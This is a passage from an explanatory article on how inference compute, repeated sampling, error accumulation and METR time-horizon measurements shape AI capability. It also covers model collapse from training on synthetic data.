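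Reasoning models also get special training, which makes it hard to tell how much of their improvement comes from longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord separated the two effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he assumes it was built on. He estimated how the reasoning model would score with answers as short as the older model's, attributed its gain over the older model at that length to training, and attributed the rest of the gain to length.

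| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest chains on the MATH problems were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers and took about 30 times as much compute to generate. The gains from training and from longer chains aren't independent, because the training taught the model to use such long chains.

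The most thorough measurements so far come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models between 5 and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test, which is far more than evaluators usually allow. When the context filled up, the model replaced earlier parts with a summary. In the main experiment, it could also submit up to 999 answers to the same problem. AISI ran this experiment both with and without telling the model whether each answer was correct.

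AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two sets of programming tasks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, raising the budget to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

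Longer tasks also need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. AISI measured models' time horizon on hacking exercises, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased the best models' horizon roughly sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14.

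These curves show how much a model can do with more computation in a particular setup, and the setup can affect the results considerably. In the hacking exercises, the models received feedback on whether they had succeeded. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues found that such feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Feedback lets a model try again after a wrong answer instead of having to decide for itself when it has finished.

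The dollar cost varies widely. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially* (Ord, 2025) estimates it from a chart by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. Ord divided the cost of completing a task by the time a human software engineer would need for it. At their cheapest, Grok 4 cost about $0.40 per hour of human work and OpenAI's o3 about $40, compared with $120 for the engineer. But costs rose steeply near the limit of each model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, half of which it failed. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, because METR had estimated them from the price of o1.

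### Many attempts at the same problem

Instead of one long answer, a model can write many separate answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92. Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and usually report its average over a set of problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

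Models with the same average pass@1 can have very different pass@50 scores. If a model with a pass@1 of 5% has a 5% chance on every problem, its pass@50 is 92%. If it always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest, its pass@50 is still 5%. Real tests mix problems that are easy, hard and impossible for the model, so the share solved usually rises slowly over a very wide range of tries. METR (2026) quotes figures for AlphaCode, an older system for programming contests, which solved almost nothing on its first try, over 15% of problems with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million.

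A high pass@50 means that a correct answer is probably among the 50 attempts, but something has to pick it out. Programmers call anything that does this a verifier, such as a set of tests for a computer program or a proof checker for a formal proof. Without a verifier, the software can take the most common answer, which works when mistakes are scattered, as in the chess experiment. But if the right answer appears 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 12% of the time, more attempts make the software more likely to choose the wrong one. METR quotes a 2024 study in which voting and scoring by another model stopped improving after several hundred attempts, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising.

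Even a good verifier can fail on hard problems, where few attempts are correct. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 5% of attempts are correct, about 84% of the accepted answers are right. If only 0.05% of attempts are correct, that figure falls to about 5%.

Separate attempts also don't provide the depth of a chain of thought, because no attempt can use the results of another. If a model that can't follow the cups in a single pass gave 50 one-word answers, they would probably include every position from 1 to 5. The pass@50 would be close to 100%, but the answers would contain no information about where the ball is.

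When a reliable verifier is available, cost-of-pass measures the average cost of getting a correct answer through repeated attempts. METR describes it as the price of one attempt divided by its probability of success. At $1 per attempt, a correct answer costs $20 on average if 5% of attempts succeed and $1,000 if 0.1% do.

### The dispute over cost

Ord thinks the cost of long answers will hold AI back. A company pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time someone asks a question. He argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models to reason, is an expensive substitute for longer answers. On OpenAI's o1 chart, results rose half as steeply with reinforcement learning as with inference, so matching the effect of 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could afford such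 increases only while they were spending very little on reinforcement learning. In October 2025, Ord concluded that this period was almost over and that longer answers would be the main remaining way to turn more computation into better results.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) accepts that longer answers account for much of the gain, but argues that the cost will not last, because smaller models learn to match older large ones, models reason more concisely, and chips get cheaper. For example, in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five per year. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that costs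 generally fall by a factor of five to ten per year. It also considers Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning weak, because it comes from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and better training methods may have changed the slope.

Ord and Epoch AI mostly measure different things. Ord tracks the best model available at each moment, whose costs can keep rising as it takes on longer tasks, while Epoch AI tracks the falling price of a fixed level of ability. Both trends can hold at once, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds evidence for both. Much of the progress in top benchmark scores required more expensive models, but the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, an ability that costs 100 times too much today becomes affordable in two to three years. High prices therefore delay access rather than block it permanently, though the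 delay matters a lot to anyone who wants the newest abilities immediately.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its figure may be too optimistic for everyday work, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. The AISI results are evidence that longer answers are not the only source of recent progress. When McFadyen and colleagues gave old and new models the same large budgets, the newer ones generally solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. Better training must have contributed, whether or not it used more computation.

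### What reasoning can't supply

Reasoning can work out what follows from information the model already has, whether from its weights, the prompt, or tools such as a search engine. A longer chain of thought can't provide a fact about the world that doesn't follow from this information.

Information theory makes this exact. Let F be the fact, W the weights, X everything that enters the context from outside, and Y everything the model writes. Then

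I(F; Y) ≤ I(F; W, X)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The model computes Y from W, X and some random numbers, and the random numbers have nothing to do with F. The output therefore can't reveal more about the fact than the weights and the outside input do.

To explain why longer reasoning did little for factual questions in its experiments, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) considers "arbitrary facts", such as a stranger's birthday, which no general pattern determines. If neither the weights nor the prompt contains any evidence about the birthday, the model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, however many tokens it writes. But if the model is given the full date of birth, it can work out which day of the week the person was born on.

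Reasoning can still help a model recall facts that it has stored but can't retrieve directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (2026) tests separately whether a fact is present in the weights and whether the model can recall it when asked. It finds that thinking mainly helps with facts that are present but hard to reach, much as a person might remember a colleague's name after thinking about the office where they met. The paper distinguishes this from producing more varied guesses, which raises the chance that at least one is right (pass@k) but doesn't make the model answer correctly every time.

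The limit is much less restrictive in mathematics. A number already determines its prime factors, and a set of axioms determines which theorems follow from it, so factoring a number or proving a theorem may take an enormous amount of computation but requires no new facts about the world. In drug development, a model can reason from chemistry and earlier trials to a good guess about whether a new drug damages the liver, but if the existing evidence leaves the question open, somebody has to test the drug.

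Feedback also counts as outside input. A model with 999 submissions could find a stranger's birthday by trying every date, if a grader marked each submission correct or incorrect. All the information would come from the grader. Likewise, an agent that runs experiments or tests its code can learn things it couldn't have worked out by thinking alone.

Whatever a model works out disappears with the rest of the context when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it or the developer trains a model on it.

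## Whether errors accumulate in long outputs

An autoregressive model can't take back a token. If it writes 17 × 6 = 112 early in an answer, the wrong product stays in the context from which it predicts every later token. A long answer gives the model many chances to make such a mistake, and an agent's session gives it even more. The length of task a model can handle therefore depends on how often it makes mistakes and what happens after them.

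### Exposure bias

During pretraining, teacher forcing means that a model only ever continues text from its training data, but when it writes an answer, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The worry is that after one odd token, the model is continuing a kind of text it was never trained on, so it produces another odd token, and so on.

Two groups tried to fix this in 2015, when most language models were still recurrent networks. Samy Bengio and colleagues at Google proposed scheduled sampling, which sometimes replaces the true previous token with the model's own guess during training, rarely at first and more often later. But the target token doesn't change to fit the guess. If the text is "the cat slept all day" and the guess "on" replaces "all", scheduled sampling still trains the model to write "day" next, which gives "the cat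 slept on day".

Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, so that the model trained on sequences it had written. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this teaches a model to correct its mistakes rather than make more. Today's reasoning models get a lot of reinforcement learning, so they have far more practice with their own mistakes than a base model.

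Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan made the separate point in 2024 that teacher forcing can teach a model the wrong thing in the first place. Their test uses a map with several paths out from a central point. The model gets the point at the end of one path and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out the route from the centre to that point. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to work out which path leads to the goal. At each later step, it can look up the one connection that leads onward.

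In training, the correct previous point is always in the input, so the model quickly learns to look up the next connection. It then gets most of the route right without learning to find the correct path. With five paths, it chooses the right first step about one time in five. When the model wrote the route backwards from the goal instead, every step became a simple lookup and it could solve the task. The original failure happens at the first step, before any error could accumulate, so practice at recovering from mistakes wouldn't fix it.

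### LeCun's argument

The best-known argument that errors must accumulate comes from Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. In a debate at New York University in March 2023, he showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

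P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The arithmetic is correct, but the table also shows how much depends on e. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with a success rate of s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

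H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing one of about 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets the model handle tasks ten times as long. Accuracy per step can therefore improve by smaller and smaller amounts while the length of the tasks keeps growing exponentially. The formula sets no lower limit on e, the error rate per step.

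It also assumes that errors are independent, that their rate is constant, and that the model never recovers from one. The first two assumptions can fail in ways that help the model. By the chain rule, the probability of completing n steps without an error is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ), where eₖ is the error rate at step k if all earlier steps were correct. These rates can differ, since the rest of a proof may be routine once the model has found the right approach. If the error rate is 1% at the first step, half that at the second, a third at the third and so on, the model completes 1,000 steps without an error 93% of the time.

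Error rates can also differ between tasks. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and errs at 2% of steps on the others. Its average error rate at the first step is 1%. After 1,000 steps, half of its answers are still correct, whereas only 0.004% would be if it erred at 1% of steps on every task.

Recovery changes the result even more. Suppose a model that is on the right track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a model that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of repairing the error at each later step. As the text gets longer, the share of the time the model is on the right track settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%. With no chance of repair, the same calculation gives zero, which is LeCun's result.

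The assumptions could also be too optimistic, if each error makes the next one more likely. Only experiments can show whether they overestimate or underestimate the model's accuracy.

### Adding up numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues designed an exercise that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −40, the total after those two words is −28.

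The team tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this result.

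Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Errors carried over from earlier totals don't explain the drop, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The growing context may have made the task harder, or the models' earlier mistakes may have made new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100.

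Both explanations were right. With an error-free history, the models were still somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. The more errors the researchers put into the history, the further accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, so size largely solved the problem of context length, but it didn't solve self-conditioning.

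In-context learning is a likely cause. The model extends the pattern in its context, so after a long list of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation. LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate was therefore too optimistic for these models.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models could reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed at the task, not just to continue the text, and because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn more or less afresh. Removing old turns from the context also helped models that didn't reason, but prompting them to check their answers helped only partly.

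The researchers also measured how many words models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six. Its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By LeCun's formula, an 80% chance of completing 2,176 steps means an error rate of about 0.01% per step, the lowest rate in the table above.

Looking up and adding small numbers is far easier than most steps in real work, and a model can split a long sum into parts. But the team also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including a simulated online shop.

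### Finding and fixing mistakes

In their main measure, Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed after its first mistake, even if the model could have corrected that mistake later. In real tasks, models can correct many of their mistakes. A model can't delete "17 × 6 = 112" after writing it, but it can write "wait, 17 × 6 is 102" and use 102 from then on.

Outside feedback makes errors much easier to correct. When an agent runs a faulty program, the error message often gives the line where the program stopped. Without such help, the model has to look for the fault using the same weights that produced it. If those weights assign a high probability to 112 as the product, they may well do so again on a second reading. The model may also change a right answer to a wrong one.

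A 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found that self-correction works well when a model has reliable feedback from outside. It found no good evidence that simply prompting a model to criticise and revise its answer works, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. For example, a model that has solved an equation can put the solution back into it and see whether both sides match.

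Training can improve self-correction, as the survey also noted. In the 2024 RISE experiments, Yuxiao Qu and colleagues trained models on series of attempts at the same mathematics problem. After a model made an attempt, they got a better one from a stronger model or by picking the best of several new attempts by the same model. They then trained the model to produce the better attempt after the worse one. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models trained this way kept improving over several attempts. They also did better than several single-attempt methods that used the same amount of computation.

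RISE used problems with known answers, so the researchers could tell during training which attempts were better. Its results are good evidence that a model can learn to recover from errors, which contradicts LeCun's third assumption, but weaker evidence that it can do so in subjects where it is hard to tell which attempt is better.

### A half-life for AI agents

LeCun's formula measures length in tokens. For agents, a more natural measure is how long a task takes a person, which is what METR uses. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

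Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate on a task of t minutes is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is its 50% time horizon. In survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail, this is a constant hazard rate, and h is a half-life, as with radioactive atoms. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

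The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord found that his curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. He took this as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting errors, though Ord points out that combining results from people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

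Later models provide a harder test. The forum user tdo (2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Claude Opus 4.5. Both sets of figures come from METR's original collection of tasks, as do Ord's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
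|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

For Opus 4.5, the prediction is more than three times too high. An agent with a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes should complete 94% of 27-minute tasks, but Opus 4.5's measured success rate was 80%. The measurements are noisy, particularly for Opus 4.5. But the predictions are too high for all three models, by a growing margin, so a single half-life doesn't describe these agents.

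### Uneven tasks

The most obvious explanation is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose Opus 4.5 never failed on half of the tasks and had a half-life of 37 minutes on the rest. It would complete 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, which matches both measurements, even though its failure rate never changes during any task. The real mixture can't be this simple, but the example shows that uneven difficulty is enough to produce the gap.

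METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, six runs on the same task would all have succeeded less than 2% of the time. So a 50% success rate often means that the agent can do some tasks and not others, rather than that it may make a mistake at any moment.

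After other researchers fitted more flexible curves to the data, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in 2026 and concluded that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that METR's curves can't support this conclusion either. If a model's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, a curve of METR's type fits failure rates that stay constant within each task but differ between tasks. It also fits failure rates that rise or fall during a task. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon.

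Repeated runs are more informative. In Zhao's model, if failure rates are constant within each task, the horizon for succeeding twice in a row is exactly half the horizon for succeeding once. If the horizon falls by less than half, the failure rate rises during a task. In pairs of runs that METR had launched in different batches, the horizon fell by less than half for all five leading models in METR's first data release. With the newer collection of tasks, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

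Zhao doesn't take this as proof that agents get worse as they work, since the same pattern could appear if human time is only a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Telling these explanations apart requires testing agents on the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues did this with their sums. Error rates rose in models without reasoning, but reasoning removed the effect of past mistakes, so the results don't settle the question for current agents.

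Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, provides independent evidence that the time a task takes people is a loose measure of its difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The measured 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small change in success rate could change the measured horizon substantially.

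### METR's measurements since GPT-4

METR enlarged its collection of tasks in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with it, and most of the new values lay within the old margins of error. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded figures:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
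| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold. If Ord's model were right, the failure rate per minute of human work would have fallen by the same factor. All of these models write one token at a time, so LeCun was wrong to treat the error rate as a fixed property of the design. He could fairly reply that companies have changed much else, including long reasoning and reinforcement learning. Agents also use outside tools, and Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* attributes much of the recent improvement to these tools.

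The individual figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few to show where its ability ends. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Marcus puts at about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

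The trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis including the uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal differences between people, would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on computation.

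METR warns against several common readings of the horizon. A horizon of eight hours describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people. It also doesn't mean that an agent can do a normal day's work, because METR's tasks are self-contained, a program can check the results, and the people who set the times were new to each project. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

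METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a 1,000-hour task, because an agent can do each one separately. It is interested in tasks like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. These are also the tasks in which an early mistake can do the most damage.

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard for anyone who needs reliable work. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the published horizons also overstate what agents can do in practice. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are much shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

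*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's latest results, which come partly from much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. An agent doing such work gets no error message for a mistake it made an hour ago, so it has to notice the mistake itself.

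## Training on a model's own unchecked output

A mistake in a chatbot's answer normally disappears with the conversation. But if the answer is published on a website, for example as a description of a hotel's rooms, a later model may learn the mistake during pretraining and repeat it in new text, which may then be used to train another model. Researchers call the damage from such repeated training "model collapse". Some people expect this loop to make models smarter without limit, while others expect it to ruin them.

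### Why a model's own samples teach it nothing

Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 as the capital of Australia and "Sydney" a probability of 0.3. If it writes many texts that name the capital, about 70% of them will name Canberra and 30% Sydney. If the model is then trained on these texts with a step size of 1, each text that names Canberra raises the score for "Canberra" by 0.3, and each text that names Sydney lowers it by 0.7. Since 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7, the changes cancel out and the model still gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3.

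The same holds for any text. If samples come from a model with probabilities p, the average loss of a model with probabilities q is

−Σ p(x) ln q(x)

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. This is smallest when q equals p, so the best possible fit to a model's own samples is the model itself. As with reasoning, the samples can't reveal more about the world than the weights and prompts that produced them.

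This applies to samples drawn at a temperature of 1. At lower temperatures, the model writes its most probable answer more often than it would at 1, so training on the text makes it more confident in that answer. This helps when the most probable answer is correct, as with Canberra, but when a wrong answer has a probability of 0.6, it makes the error nearly permanent.

### How rare cases disappear

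The changes cancel only on average. In a sample of ten texts, six or eight might name Canberra instead of seven, and the next model learns that proportion. Its samples then vary around the new value, with no tendency to move back towards the old one. If each model copies the proportions in its sample, one of the cities eventually vanishes from the sample by chance and can't return. There is a 70% chance that the surviving answer is Canberra and a 30% chance that it is Sydney.

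Rare items go first. A word that makes up one in a thousand of the words in a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 words. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long words last when each model estimates word frequencies by counting. If a word occurs m times in the original text, its probability of surviving k rounds is at least

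1 − e^(−m/k)

A word that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive ten rounds and has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds. A word that occurs once is guaranteed only about a 10% chance of surviving ten rounds.

The same loss affects the spread of numerical data. Suppose the model is a bell curve with a mean and a variance, and each round fits a new curve to n samples from the previous one. The usual best-fit variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because that mean is itself fitted to the sample, the distances come out slightly too small, and the expected variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) each round. With 100 samples per round, after 100 rounds it is

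0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

or 37% of its original value. With 10,000 samples per round, 99% would remain.

Statisticians often correct for the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the expected variance constant, but *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. With 100 samples, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds. The average stays constant because the variance grows severalfold in a few runs.

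Unlike a model that only counts words, a language model uses softmax, which never gives a token zero probability, so a lost word could come back. But neural networks add errors of their own. Shumailov and colleagues point out that, even with unlimited samples, a network may be unable to represent the true distribution, or training may fail to find the right weights.

### Collapse in small models

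Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a paper in *Nature*. They used OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million weights, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Training on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset of the same size, and they trained the next model on it. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

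Without any of the original text, the later models' perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse, though still far better than the model's had been before it saw any Wikipedia articles. With a random 10% of the original data mixed in each time, the loss was minor. The deterioration was more visible in the samples. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with text about architecture, the fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

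The models wrote these texts with beam search, which favours probable continuations, so decoding probably removed some rare material beyond what sampling lost. Repetition doesn't fully explain the results, however, because penalising repeated phrases doubled the perplexity.

*Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* (Herel and Mikolov, 2024) tested a more extreme loop, in which GPT-2 repeatedly wrote a short text and updated its weights on that text alone. In one run, the model was repeating sentences about a "final" software release by step 100, and at step 133 it produced only repetition. Its loss on its own text was then close to zero, while its loss on Wikipedia articles had risen. Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion weights, collapsed sooner. Because each update used a single text, that text's peculiarities were not averaged out, and the loop included no real text to correct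 the model.

### Keeping the real data

Both experiments discard most or all of the human text after the first round, whereas old web pages stay online when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing the data each round and accumulating it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. They then trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on the new stories plus all the earlier ones. The table gives the cross-entropy loss on test stories. The first model was trained only on the original collection.

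| Model | First model | Fourth, data accumulated | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

A loss of 9.85 corresponds to a perplexity of about 19,000. Stories generated at low temperature vary so little that later models trained on them can barely predict real ones. Even these stories did no harm when the original collection stayed in the training data.

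The models with accumulated data also trained for longer, because the dataset grew, so their small improvement doesn't show that they learned anything about stories from their own output. In a test with a fifth of the stories, adding three rounds of synthetic text lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28. Training on the original stories three times lowered it to 1.99, with less training overall.

To explain why the error stays bounded, Gerstgrasser and colleagues analyse linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to noisy data. Each round adds an equally large batch of data, labelled by the latest model plus fresh random noise. If the new batch replaces the old ones, its noise affects the next model in full, on top of all the earlier errors. After n rounds, the expected squared error is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of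 the data, so its noise counts for 1/i as much and adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Training data | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch only | 10 | 100 |
| n batches, all from the newest model | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Real batch and all synthetic batches | 1.55 | 1.63 |
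| n real batches, for comparison | about 0.1 | about 0.01 |

The second row shows that a larger dataset slows the growth of the error but doesn't stop it. The last row assumes that each batch is large compared with the number of quantities the model has to estimate. Accumulating data limits the error, but one real batch and 99 synthetic ones still leave it about 63% higher than at the start, whereas a hundred real batches would have reduced it to a hundredth of its starting value.

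When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces, however, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulated data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories largely disappeared.

### Whether 1% is enough to cause collapse

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) make a seemingly opposite claim, that synthetic data can cause collapse even when it is only 1% of the training data, however much real data there is. They also analyse regression, but by "collapse" they mean that adding more data eventually stops improving the model.

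Suppose taxi fares actually rise by $2 per kilometre, but the synthetic data imply $3. If 1% of the data are synthetic, the fitted rate approaches $2.01 as more data are added in the same proportions, so the squared error levels off above zero. In the simplest case with very large datasets, Dohmatob and colleagues' formula gives a minimum error proportional to the square of the synthetic share. With 1% synthetic data, this minimum is one ten-thousandth of the error with synthetic data alone, and with 10% it is one hundredth.

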